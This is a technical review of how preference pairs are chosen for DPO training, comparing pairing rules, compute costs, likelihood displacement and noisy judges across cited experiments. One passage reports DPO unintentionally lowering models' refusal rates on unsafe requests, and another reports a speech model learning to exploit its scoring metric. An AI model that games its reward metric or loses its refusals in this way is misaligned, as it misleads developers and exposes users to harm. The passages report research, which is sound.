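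Choosing both sides from a fixed pair of models brings another risk. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested the shortcut used for Olmo 3, in which the larger model always supplies the chosen response and the smaller one the rejected response. If one model has a habit that the other lacks, that habit predicts the label on every prompt. For a feature f that appears in a share p_c of chosen responses and p_r of rejected ones, someone who looks only at f can guess the label with accuracy:

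Acc_f = 1/2 + |p_c − p_r| / 2

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, bullet points alone identify the chosen response 75% of the time. More data does not change this, because the two models' habits stay the same.

Curci and colleagues found such habits in several pairs of models. When paired with Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-4B wrote the longer response in 82% of cases. In a dataset of responses from many models, ranked by a judge, the chosen response was longer in only 55% of pairs. For two pairs of models, classifiers using only formatting predicted which model had written an answer to a mathematical problem, and one of them scored perfectly on the researchers' measure.

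They then trained OLMo2-1B, which averaged 38.75% on four tests before DPO. The judge-ranked dataset raised the average by 4.80 points, while data from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.14. During training, models learned to distinguish chosen from rejected responses much more accurately on the single-pair data, but their test scores did not improve to match. The comparison changes both the number of models and the way of assigning labels, so it doesn't show that stylistic habits explain the whole difference. Data from nine models without a judge gave better results than the average single pair for three of the four models tested, but much worse results than the judge-ranked data.

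Cai and colleagues also took chosen responses from one model and rejected responses from another, and their models improved. But their labels were verified, and the trained model had already learned from the same stronger model's solutions, so imitating its style was less of a shortcut. They also worked on one kind of task at a time, while Curci and colleagues used a mixture of instructions, mathematics and programming.

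When one model writes all the candidate responses, knowing which model wrote a response doesn't help predict whether it was chosen or rejected. The scorer may still prefer long or heavily formatted responses, which would make those features more common among the chosen ones. When several models write the candidates, the strongest is likely to write many of the top responses and the weakest many of the bottom ones. Pairing the best response with the worst could then come close to always comparing the same two models, whereas the middle ranks would probably contain a more even mix of models.

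## Taking several pairs from the same prompt

With eight candidates per prompt, head-to-tail pairing gives three more pairs than best-with-worst pairing. The extra pairs require no further sampling or scoring, but training on them takes compute that the developer could use for new prompts.

### The cost of the extra pairs

Suppose a developer samples eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Best-with-worst pairing produces 1,000 pairs and head-to-tail pairing produces 4,000, so one pass through the head-to-tail data takes four times as much training.

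As a common rule of thumb, running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and training it takes about six. If all responses are equally long, sampling eight of them takes 8 × 2 = 16 units of compute. Training on one pair also takes 16, because each of the two responses goes through the trained model (six) and the reference model (two). Each prompt therefore takes 32 units with one best-with-worst pair and 80 with four head-to-tail pairs. With the compute needed for 4,000 head-to-tail pairs from 1,000 prompts, the developer could have 2,500 best-with-worst pairs from 2,500 prompts. The real number is probably lower than 2,500, since this estimate leaves out scoring, and generating text uses hardware less efficiently than training does.

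A developer can also change the number of prompts while keeping the total number of responses and pairs fixed. Every row below uses 8,000 responses and 4,000 pairs. The gaps are averages for normally distributed rewards, measured in standard deviations.

| Prompts | Candidates per prompt | Head-to-tail pairs per prompt | Average reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 2 | 1.33 |
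| 4,000 | 2 | 1 | 1.13 |

Using 4,000 prompts instead of 1,000 narrows the average gap by about a fifth. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a model learns from new prompts.

### More pairs or more prompts

The most direct test comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on building the open model of that name. The model's developers made datasets of 64,000, 180,000 and 383,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, which has four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts. The largest dataset contains nearly all of the six possible pairs per prompt. Training on it gave about the same average performance as training on the smallest, with slight drops on GSM8K, AlpacaEval and a reading test called DROP, but adding pairs with new prompts improved several scores. The final recipe took one pair per prompt, matching the highest-rated response with a random lower-rated one.

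Head-to-tail pairing would have produced about 128,000 pairs from the same responses, within the range the developers tested. But their larger datasets also included pairs such as 1–2 and 3–4, which head-to-tail pairing leaves out.

*Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment* (2024) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. With the same number of annotations, ranking more responses per prompt raised the average reward more than adding prompts did. However, those longer rankings contained new responses, while the Tulu experiment made new pairs from the same four responses. Longer rankings also helped supervised fine-tuning, which needs no pairs, because a larger sample is more likely to include a good response, and best-with-worst pairing benefits for the same reason.

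There is a limit to how few prompts a developer can use. In *Annotation-Efficient Language Model Alignment via Diverse and Representative Response Texts* (2024), researchers trained a Mistral model with a fixed budget of annotated responses. These are the win rates according to one of their three evaluators, where the model before DPO scores 50%:

| Share of prompts | Responses per prompt | Pair | Win rate |
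|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2 | The only one | 59.3–59.9% |
| 1/2 | 4 | Best with worst | 60.3% |
| 1/4 | 8 | Best with worst | 60.6% |
| 1/64 | 128 | Best with worst | 51.6% |

With eight responses per prompt, best-with-worst pairing matched the first row using a quarter as many prompts and training pairs. Head-to-tail pairing would have produced as many pairs as the first row without further annotation, but the researchers did not test it. Extra pairs might matter most in the last row, where 128 responses yielded a single pair.

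An experiment with image generators gives some support for using more responses per prompt. *DreamBoothDPO* (2025) trains them to depict a particular subject, and its gains shrank substantially when the researchers generated four images per prompt instead of ten. They attribute this to the number of possible pairs, which rises from six to 45 while the number of images rises only 2.5 times. But ten images also include better and worse extremes than four, so the number of pairs may not fully explain the difference. The researchers also found that, with a second round of DPO, 1,000 prompts gave results comparable to 4,000.

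### Repeated prompts and overfitting

In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) tested extra pairs on a very small scale. They trained GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, to continue Shakespeare's sonnets from the first three lines. Each pair used the original continuation as the chosen response and one of the model's own as the rejected response. They measured quality with chrF, which counts the short runs of characters that a continuation shares with the original.

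Feng and Yang built one dataset of 65 pairs, one from each of 65 sonnets the model had not seen in supervised training. They built another from the same 65 prompts, using up to five rejected continuations per sonnet, which gave 325 pairs. Training on the 65 pairs raised chrF by 0.28 over supervised training, and training on 97 pairs from sonnets the model had already seen raised it by 0.19. The 325 pairs gave no gain, and the best score came before DPO began. Feng and Yang think that repeating the same prompts with slightly different rejected responses made training unstable.

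This is weak evidence against extra pairs. The evaluation used only 12 sonnets, and the supervised model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.28 across random seeds, as large as the biggest gain. The larger dataset also repeated each chosen response five times. Pairing the best response with every other one would cause similar repetition, but head-to-tail pairing uses each response only once.

OpenAI developers had a similar problem before DPO existed, when they trained the reward model for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. People ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), shuffling these comparisons into one dataset made the reward model overfit in a single pass. With nine responses, each one appeared in eight comparisons, so the model trained on it eight times.

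The InstructGPT developers instead put all comparisons from a prompt in the same batch and averaged their losses. The model then processed each response once, which stopped the overfitting and saved compute. Averaging also keeps prompts with more responses from dominating the loss, as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

The same method can reduce the compute DPO needs to train on all pairs. The loss on a pair depends only on the log-probabilities of its two responses, so processing eight responses together gives the log-probabilities needed for all 28 pairs. Head-to-tail pairing needs the same eight log-probabilities for its four pairs. If a prompt's responses fit in memory together, training therefore takes about the same compute with either rule, and head-to-tail pairing loses its main compute advantage.

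Head-to-tail pairing still repeats each prompt N/2 times, and grouping the pairs would keep those repeats within one update.

### Comparison graphs

Head-to-tail pairing splits N responses into N/2 separate pairs, while pairing the best response with every other, or using all pairs, connects all the responses through comparisons. This matters because the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards. With eight responses, for example, head-to-tail pairing compares the second and seventh only with each other. Adding 100 to both of their rewards changes none of the predicted preferences in the data, so the data cannot show whether the second response is better or worse than the first.

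*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) therefore assumes a connected graph, since otherwise even unlimited judgements could not determine the rewards. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) makes the same assumption and examines which connected graphs give the most accurate estimates. The accuracy depends on the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that records which points the lines join and how many judgements each line receives.

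The values in the table come from the standard large-sample formula for eight responses of nearly equal quality, assuming a fixed number of independent judgements spread evenly over the lines.

| Comparisons | Lines | Connected | Squared error, relative to all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 28 | Yes | 1 |
| Best with every other | 7 | Yes | 1.75 |
| Chain of neighbours (1–2, 2–3 and so on) | 7 | Yes | 3 |
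| Head-to-tail | 4 | No | No limit |
| Offset | 4 | No | No limit |

These figures apply to a model that has to learn a separate reward for every response, whereas a language model can generalise. If it learns from other prompts that accurate answers beat vague ones, it can apply this to the top two responses even if no training pair compares them. Ordinary DPO already depends on such generalisation, because best-with-worst pairing uses only one pair per prompt and leaves out the other responses.

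The graph also determines how DPO treats each rank at the first training step, when all pairs have equal weight. Every win pushes a response up and every loss pushes it down by the same amount. The table gives wins minus losses, divided by the number of pairs.

| Rule | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best with worst | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Head-to-tail | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
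| Best with every other | +1 | −0.14 | −0.14 | −0.14 | −0.14 | −0.14 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| All pairs | +0.25 | +0.18 | +0.11 | +0.04 | −0.04 | −0.11 | −0.18 | −0.25 |

Head-to-tail pairing pushes the fourth response up as hard as the first. Using all pairs pushes the first response up by the same amount but the fourth only a seventh as much, because the fourth loses three of its seven comparisons. The extra comparisons let DPO reflect the order within the upper half, even though each label records only a winner and a loser.

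### Choosing which comparisons to label

Han and colleagues ask which pairs a developer should send to human annotators when there is money for only n judgements. They measure the result by how far the DPO-trained model falls short of the best possible model under the RLHF objective. For large enough n, they prove that this shortfall is at most a constant times:

tr(I · Σ†) / n

The matrix I describes how strongly each change to the model's parameters affects its output. The matrix Σ describes how much information the selected pairs provide about each change, † denotes a kind of inverse, and tr adds up the diagonal entries. The expression is small when the pairs are informative about the changes that most affect the output. Han and colleagues also prove that no method of learning from the same pairs can do better, on average over the possible true preferences, than a smaller constant times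 this expression.

If the model has a separate parameter for every response, Σ is the Laplacian of the comparison graph, up to a constant factor. Head-to-tail pairing then violates the upper bound's assumption that the pairs provide information about every change the model could learn. With shared parameters, pairs from many prompts may together provide that information, so the theorem does not rule out head-to-tail pairing for real language models.

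The best selection depends on the ideal model's parameters, which nobody knows in advance. Han and colleagues use the reference model's parameters instead and prove that this works nearly as well if the two models are close.

They tested the method in simulations and on two small language models:

- In a simulation with 200 prompts and 16 responses each, their selection reduced the shortfall by 4% to 44% compared with an earlier method called Dope, and by 58% to 61% compared with a single-batch version of another, ActiveDPO.
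- For film reviews, they generated eight responses to each of 175 prompts and selected one pair per prompt. GPT-2-large earned more reward for a given distance from the reference model than it did after training on arbitrary pairs.
- For dialogue, they selected 50% or 60% of 160,800 existing pairs to train Pythia-2.8B. GPT-4.1 preferred its responses more often than those of a model trained on the same number of arbitrary pairs.

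These experiments show that a model learns more from some comparisons than from others. However, none of them used best-with-worst or head-to-tail pairing as a baseline, and the method is meant for responses that nobody has ranked yet.

Clever selection may also help less in online DPO, where the model keeps generating new responses during training. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares ways of selecting pairs in this setting, with the prompts, starting model and training budget held fixed, and concludes that it is hard to do better than choosing pairs at random.

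### Uneven comparison counts

How often each comparison appears can decide which response DPO favours, even when the labels follow the true preferences. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* shows this with three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The model has one adjustable number, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so it can make A more likely only by making B less likely. θ starts at zero, so each response has a probability of one third and the average reward is 1.

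| Comparisons A–B, B–C, A–C | θ after DPO | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 50 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.895 |
| 10, 10, 10 | −0.43 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.17 |

In the first dataset, most comparisons are between A and C, and A usually wins. The model fits them by raising A, which lowers B. B, the best response, becomes the least likely, and the average reward falls below its starting value. With even comparison counts, B becomes the most likely response, but C still ranks above A because one number cannot represent the full order.

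At the start of training, an average A–C comparison pulls θ up with a strength of 0.23, while an average A–B comparison pulls it down with a strength of 0.46 and an average B–C comparison with a strength of 0.38. With five A–B and five B–C comparisons, training goes the wrong way once there are 19 or more A–C comparisons.

Pairing rules also determine how often each pair of responses is compared, since they include some pairs and leave out others. Suppose a model gives four responses, ordered from best to worst, probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ), 1 and 1. Head-to-tail pairing compares the first with the fourth, which pushes θ up, and the second with the third, which pushes θ down equally strongly. These effects cancel, so the model learns nothing. Offset pairing has the same problem. Best-with-worst pairing, best-with-every-other pairing and all-pairs construction all raise the probability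 of the best response.

Real language models have billions of parameters, so their pairs would rarely cancel so completely. But if the top two responses have much in common, training may still not separate them unless they are paired with each other or the model learns the difference from other prompts.

### Losses that use the whole ranking

Like the Plackett-Luce loss, several newer losses use all N responses at once, so the developer doesn't have to choose pairs. *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assigns each response a target share, larger for better responses. Training moves the model's own shares, which are computed from its implicit rewards, toward these targets. Across four models, this listwise loss raised average accuracy on six benchmarks by 1.0 to 4.8 points over ordinary DPO. The method also mixes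 rankings by several criteria, such as helpfulness and honesty, so the gain may not come only from using more responses.

*Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (Wang, Ermon and colleagues, 2026) uses the scores directly to train image models. The method converts a prompt's N scores into positive shares that add up to one, then subtracts 1/N from each. Training raises the implicit reward of responses with a positive result and lowers it for those with a negative result.

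With the method's temperature set to 1, this gives +0.238 for the best of the eight responses in the worked example, −0.023 for the fourth, −0.049 for the fifth and −0.104 for the worst. It treats the fourth and fifth responses almost alike, whereas head-to-tail pairing pushes them apart as hard as it does the best and the worst. The loss also gives each response a finite target, so a small difference in score does not make the margin grow indefinitely.

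Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, introduce GraphDPO, which compares each response with all the responses that scored lower. Writing s for a response's implicit reward, the loss for response i is:

ℓᵢ = −sᵢ + log [exp(sᵢ) + Σ exp(sⱼ)]

The sum covers every response j that ranks strictly below i, so lowering the loss raises i relative to all of them. GraphDPO averages this loss over all responses that rank strictly above at least one other. With two responses and a clear winner, this average is the ordinary DPO loss.

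GraphDPO's graph has no line between tied responses. In one example, eight programs pass 100%, 100%, 60%, 60%, 60%, 0%, 0% and 0% of their tests. Seven of the 28 possible pairs are ties, so GraphDPO uses the other 21. Head-to-tail pairing would give three usable pairs and one tie between two programs at 60%.

Liu and colleagues trained four-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH-500) and programming (APPS). For each method, they sampled eight responses per prompt, and DPO used only the best and the worst. PRO and LiPO are listwise methods that require a strict ranking. The table gives accuracy in percent.

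| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best with worst | 87.05 | 82.70 | 68.35 |
| PRO | 88.82 | 82.30 | 68.84 |
| LiPO | 89.65 | 85.40 | 68.96 |
| GraphDPO | 92.42 | 87.40 | 72.93 |

GraphDPO beat DPO by 4.6 to 5.4 points. Adding a verified solution to each group of responses raised its scores slightly, to 92.75, 88.87 and 73.76. PRO also used all eight responses but barely improved on DPO except on GSM8K. Liu and colleagues attribute this to ties, since under a strict ranking the model trains on an arbitrary ordering of equally good responses.

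Using more responses explains only part of GraphDPO's lead over DPO. With only two responses per prompt, GraphDPO scored 88.78 on GSM8K, 1.7 points above the DPO model, whose training data was selected from eight responses per prompt. With two responses, GraphDPO's preference loss is the same as DPO's, so some other difference between the two training runs probably explains about a third of the 5.4-point lead. Going from two responses to four raised the score to 92.04, and going from four to eight added only another 0.38 points.

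The experiments also provide little evidence about fine distinctions in a ranking. The mathematics checkers only mark answers right or wrong, so GraphDPO compared correct answers with incorrect ones and ignored any order within each group. APPS allows partial credit, but in a sample of 400 prompts, the starting model's eight programs received three or more different scores on only 17.8%. On more than half of the prompts, all eight programs tied, so no pairing rule could produce a usable pair.

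Liu and colleagues did not train DPO on head-to-tail pairs or on all untied pairs from the same responses. Their results show that the responses between the best and the worst can be useful when the labels are reliable and the loss skips ties, but they don't measure how much of that benefit four separate pairs would provide.

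## Effects on training stability and output quality

A developer can judge whether DPO training is stable by repeating the run with different random seeds, comparing the model's best score with its scores late in training, and tracking how likely the model is to produce the chosen and rejected responses. Repeating the run matters most when gains are small, as in Feng and Yang's sonnet experiment. The response probabilities are harder to interpret, because the chosen responses can become less likely even as the model improves.

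### Likelihood displacement

The DPO loss can fall while both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one's log-probability falls more. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses "likelihood displacement". The lost probability must go to other responses. The displacement is benign if those are about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

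Their smallest experiments used a single prompt that asked the model to say in one word whether it agreed with a statement. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the answers that gained most. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as "yes". Each drop is measured to the lowest point in training and averaged over ten runs.

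The model stores a vector for each word, and training shifts its output in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. If the two words are similar, the subtraction cancels most of what they share. For example, "No" minus "Never" leaves little of the negative meaning, so the remaining direction can favour an unrelated or opposite word.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H⁺ be the sum of the model's internal vectors across the chosen response, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected one. Then:

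CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly. To test the score, Razin and colleagues took sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs from five points between the lowest and highest scores, and trained a model on each set. The chosen responses lost more probability as the score rose, but gained probability in the lowest-scoring set. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

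They also trained two models to refuse unsafe requests. They sampled two responses to each request, always preferred a refusal to a non-refusal, and used a reward model to break ties. Both models already refused most requests, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. DPO cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop. Pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have high scores, and training on either kind alone lowered the refusal rate.

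This experiment suggests a risk for rules that use the whole ranking. Suppose eight responses to an unsafe request include six refusals, all ranked above the two non-refusals. Best-with-worst pairing matches a refusal with a non-refusal. Head-to-tail pairing gives two such pairs (1–8 and 2–7) and two pairs of refusals (3–6 and 4–5). Offset pairing also gives two of each. Half the pairs from either rule would then contain two refusals, the kind of pair that made the models less safe.

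The risk is less clear for ordinary instructions. Two responses with nearly equal rewards can differ greatly in content, and the reward gap does not measure how similarly the model represents them. Razin and colleagues also think displacement is often benign in general instruction tuning, because DPO usually improves models there.

### How the rejected response can dominate the loss

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, explain why lowering the rejected response is an easy way to reduce the loss. Suppose a model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. Halving the rejected probability to 0.05 widens the margin exactly as much as doubling the chosen probability to 0.8. The first change moves 5 percentage points of probability and the second moves 40. Treating the two probabilities as adjustable numbers, the slopes of the loss are:

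∂L/∂π(y⁺) = −β · σ(−m) / π(y⁺)

∂L/∂π(y⁻) = β · σ(−m) / π(y⁻)

At the start, the slope for the rejected response is four times as steep as for the chosen one. It gets steeper as π(y⁻) approaches zero, because σ(−m) shrinks more slowly than π(y⁻) when β is below 1. The loss can also approach zero at almost any probability of the chosen response, if the probability of the rejected one becomes small enough.

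Training a real language model adjusts parameters, not probabilities, so Cho and colleagues' conclusion that the updates can grow without limit is too strong. In the DPO gradient, the log-probabilities of the two responses have equal and opposite weights. The imbalance arises because a log-probability can fall indefinitely but cannot rise above zero, and because the two responses share parameters, so lowering one response's log-probability can also lower the other's.

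To limit the imbalance, Cho and colleagues replace the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture of the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model assign to it. Lowering the rejected response's probability then reduces the loss only up to a point. They prove that, for a single pair and a steadily falling loss, the chosen response keeps at least a fixed fraction of its original probability.

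Many developers add an ordinary fine-tuning term that directly raises the probability of the chosen response. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a run with such a term ended with an implicit reward of −14.2 for the rejected responses, while the reward for the chosen ones stayed between −0.072 and +0.052. Almost the whole margin came from making the rejected responses less likely. The model still lost ability on tasks outside its training data, so keeping the probability of the chosen responses from falling did not prevent all the damage.

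Once displacement begins in ordinary DPO, it tends to continue. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries of Reddit posts. With ordinary DPO, 99.99% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch lost more in the second, compared with 10.91% with the paper's modified loss.

The pairing rule can affect how long DPO training keeps pushing up a response's probability. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a DPO step pushes up the probability of a response that wins more of its comparisons than the current model predicts. When eight responses are compared in all possible pairs, the fourth-ranked response wins four of its seven comparisons, so the push fades as its predicted win rate nears 57%. Under head-to-tail pairing, it wins its only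 comparison, so the push continues because the predicted win rate never reaches 100%. A response that always wins can still lose probability because the effects of shared parameters can outweigh the push.

### Likelihood and quality in text-to-speech

Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) show in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* that these probabilities predict output quality poorly. They trained CosyVoice, a 300-million-parameter speech model, on pairs in which the rejected response came from CosyVoice itself and the chosen response came from either Qwen3-TTS, a larger speech model, or recordings of real people.

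With chosen speech from Qwen3-TTS, two epochs of DPO made both the chosen and rejected responses less likely, and the margin between them grew only because the rejected ones fell further. Negative log-likelihood per speech token rose from 2.263 to 2.581 for the chosen responses and from 2.527 to 3.927 for the rejected ones. The typical (geometric mean) probability of a token therefore fell from about 10.4% to 7.6% for the chosen speech and from 8.0% to 2.0% for the rejected speech.

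CosyVoice's speech nevertheless became easier to understand. The word error rate is the number of mistakes a speech recogniser makes relative to the length of the intended text. The table shows this rate on two test sets and the changes in log-probability per token.

| Chosen speech | β | Change, chosen | Change, rejected | Word errors, LibriTTS | Word errors, SEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 0 | 0 | 3.87% | 4.27% |
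| Qwen3-TTS | 0.1 | −0.318 | −1.400 | 3.27% | 2.60% |
| Real recordings | 0.1 | −0.348 | −1.448 | 4.59% | 6.33% |
| Real recordings | 0.01 | −3.473 | −22.301 | 29.78% | 63.02% |

The probabilities changed by nearly the same amounts in the second and third rows, but the error rate fell with synthetic speech and rose with recordings. A moderate fall in the probability of chosen responses is therefore a poor indicator of whether the model has improved. In the last row, that probability fell much further and intelligibility collapsed.

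A large fall in rejected probability is not a reliable warning on its own either. When training used a different loss, APO-zero, with β = 0.01, the rejected speech lost 9.243 per token, but the LibriTTS error rate was 3.77%, slightly lower than before training. APO-zero acts on each response separately, and the chosen speech gained a little probability.

Vu and colleagues report single training runs. Their chosen responses also came from outside CosyVoice rather than from the top of a ranking, so the experiment shows how DPO can change probabilities but not how a pairing rule affects them.

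### Whether very bad rejected responses make displacement worse

In theory, rejected responses that the model can already tell apart from the chosen ones may harm training. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which concerns models that process images and text, calls these "easy negatives". The loss on such a pair is small, but the pair's weight may not shrink enough to cancel the large, noisy gradient from the rejected response. This causes a "squeezing effect", in which the probability taken from the rejected response moves to the tokens that were already most likely.

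A low-scoring response is not necessarily an easy negative in this sense. If all the candidates come from the model being trained, even the worst of eight was likely enough for the model to sample it. The pair may become easy later, as its margin grows. Xiao and colleagues got weaker models from best-with-worst pairs despite a very low training loss. Easy negatives may be one reason, but the experiments do not establish that displacement was the cause.

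Other findings are more favorable to pairing the best responses with the worst. Razin and colleagues found the most displacement when the model represented the two responses similarly, which seems less likely when one is excellent and the other terrible. Cai and colleagues got better programs when the rejected responses used in training had lower probability under the reference model. Pan and colleagues found that making rejected responses worse brought only limited gains but did no general harm.

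Some developers exclude the worst responses. *MimicLM* uses a speech sample as the rejected response only if its word error rate is at most 0.60, and as the chosen response only if it is at most 0.30. Such limits are a sensible precaution against broken samples. No published experiment appears to vary only the rejected response's rank and track the chosen response's probability, so the effect of very bad rejected responses on displacement remains uncertain.

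### Pair selection with an unreliable judge

In *Region-Normalized DPO for Medical Image Segmentation under Noisy Judges*, Kalisch, Seibold and colleagues (2026) tested whether performance declines late in training under different pairing rules. Segmentation means marking which parts of an image belong to each organ, and the marked-up image is called a mask. For chest X-rays, they trained a weak model on two labelled images and a weak judge on three others. The model then produced 32 candidate masks for each unlabelled image, and the judge scored each one by its overlap with the judge's own mask.

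They compared four ways of choosing pairs:

- Top against base pairs the highest-scoring candidate with the model's current output.
- Top against random pairs the highest-scoring candidate with a random lower-ranked one.
- Threshold selection pairs the highest-scoring candidate with the next one whose score is lower by at least a fixed margin.
- Random selection draws any candidate as chosen and a random lower-ranked one as rejected.

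Quality is the overlap with the correct mask, where 1 is perfect. The best score is the quality on the test images at the point in training when the model did best on separate validation images. The late score is a smoothed average of quality on the validation images over the last six epochs. The two scores use different images, so they can be compared within a column but not across a row. The figures are averages over three random draws of the labelled images, with standard deviations.

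| Rule | Best score | Late score |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.558 ± 0.017 | – |
| Top against base | 0.599 ± 0.006 | 0.503 ± 0.041 |
| Top against random | 0.604 ± 0.002 | 0.565 ± 0.011 |
| Threshold | 0.604 ± 0.010 | 0.582 ± 0.014 |
| Random | 0.608 ± 0.019 | 0.594 ± 0.015 |

The best scores differ by less than the spread for random selection, so they do not show that one rule is better. The late scores differ much more, with a gap of 0.091 between random selection and top against base. A developer who stopped training at the best score would have lost little by choosing the wrong rule, but finding that point requires reliable validation data.

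The advantage of random pairs did not hold up with a better judge. Kalisch and colleagues repeated the comparison with stronger starting models, stronger judges and a set of heart scans. These are the late scores for two of the rules:

| Images and starting model | Top against random, weak judge | Random, weak judge | Top against random, strong judge | Random, strong judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
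| Chest, weak | 0.565 | 0.594 | 0.679 | 0.642 |
| Chest, strong | 0.729 | 0.730 | 0.743 | 0.717 |
| Heart, weak | 0.482 | 0.495 | 0.695 | 0.595 |
| Heart, strong | 0.645 | 0.568 | 0.720 | 0.619 |

The benefit of using the top candidate depends heavily on the quality of the judge. Using the top candidate was better than using random pairs in all four cases with a strong judge. With a weak judge, random pairs were clearly better in one case and clearly worse in another.

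None of the four rules uses head-to-tail or best-with-worst pairing. Top against base uses the model's current output as the rejected response, and that output may be quite good. If the judge has overrated the top candidate, training on this pair teaches the model to replace a better mask with a worse one.

### Why scorer errors matter most at the top

An unreliable scorer removes most of the benefit of choosing the top response, because the highest score is partly due to scoring error. If scores and true rewards are normally distributed with correlation ρ, the highest-scoring of eight responses has a true reward that is on average 1.42ρ standard deviations above the mean. That is 1.28 when ρ is 0.9 but only 0.43 when ρ is 0.3.

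Independent errors alone would not make head-to-tail pairing safer than best-with-worst pairing. Using the eight scores from the earlier worked example as the scorer's grades, the expected shares of label flips are:

| Correlation with true reward | Best with worst | Offset | Head-to-tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Below 0.01% | 2% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 26% | 37% | 38% |

Best-with-worst pairing still has the most reliable labels at the lower correlation, though about a quarter of them are wrong. It becomes riskier when the scorer makes the same mistake on many prompts, such as overrating long answers or masks that are too large. Candidates with that flaw then keep ranking at the top, so training repeatedly teaches the model to prefer it. Rules that draw from more of the ranking weaken the influence of both the scorer's mistakes and its correct judgments.

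Kalisch and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation. With a weak judge and top-against-random pairs, the late score was 0.594 with 8 candidates, 0.593 with 16 and 0.565 with 32. A larger candidate set is more likely to contain a mask that the judge overrates. Kalisch and colleagues also used the correct masks to measure how strongly mislabelled pairs influenced training, and found that this influence grew from epoch to epoch under ordinary DPO.

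*Breaking the Quality--Intelligibility Trade-off in Streaming Target Speaker Extraction* (2026) isolates the effect of the scorer in the speech task of picking out one speaker from a mixture of voices. It ranked the same set of outputs with three different metrics and paired the top and bottom candidates each time. Depending on the metric, DPO either reached a good balance of sound quality and intelligibility or collapsed as the model learned to exploit the metric.

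### Tests of the two rules on the same candidates

No published experiment in speech, music, image or text generation appears to train one model on head-to-tail pairs and another on top-versus-bottom pairs from the same candidates. Some experiments do compare related rules.

The closest comparison comes from Li and colleagues, who trained a model to remove noise and echo from speech. They formed preference pairs from the same 32 candidates per input, using either the best and worst or the top four and bottom four. Both runs took 400 training steps and combined DPO with ordinary fine-tuning. UTMOS and NISQA predict listeners' ratings, and they also used UTMOS to rank the candidates. Speaker similarity measures how well the model preserved the voice.

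| Recordings and training pairs | UTMOS | NISQA | Speaker similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without echo, before DPO | 3.91 | 3.916 | 0.691 |
| Without echo, one pair | 4.17 | 4.052 | 0.666 |
| Without echo, four pairs | 4.17 | 4.021 | 0.667 |
| With echo, before DPO | 2.03 | 2.505 | 0.445 |
| With echo, one pair | 2.95 | 2.873 | 0.469 |
| With echo, four pairs | 2.86 | 2.815 | 0.477 |

The three extra pairs did not improve predicted quality, and on recordings with echo they slightly lowered it. Li and colleagues do not report results across multiple random seeds, so these small differences may be noise.

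Those extra pairs also had much larger reward gaps than the inner pairs of a head-to-tail dataset. With 32 normally distributed rewards, ranks 4 and 29 are on average about 2.4 standard deviations apart, slightly more than the best and worst of five. Head-to-tail pairing would add 12 more pairs with smaller gaps, the smallest less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The experiment therefore suggests that extra pairs with large gaps add little, but it does not test pairs with small gaps.

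Li and colleagues also tried using the original clean recording as the chosen response. This barely improved on the starting model, with a UTMOS score of 2.06 on recordings with echo. Together with the text-to-speech results for real recordings, this suggests that using higher-quality speech as the chosen response does not always help if the model did not generate it.

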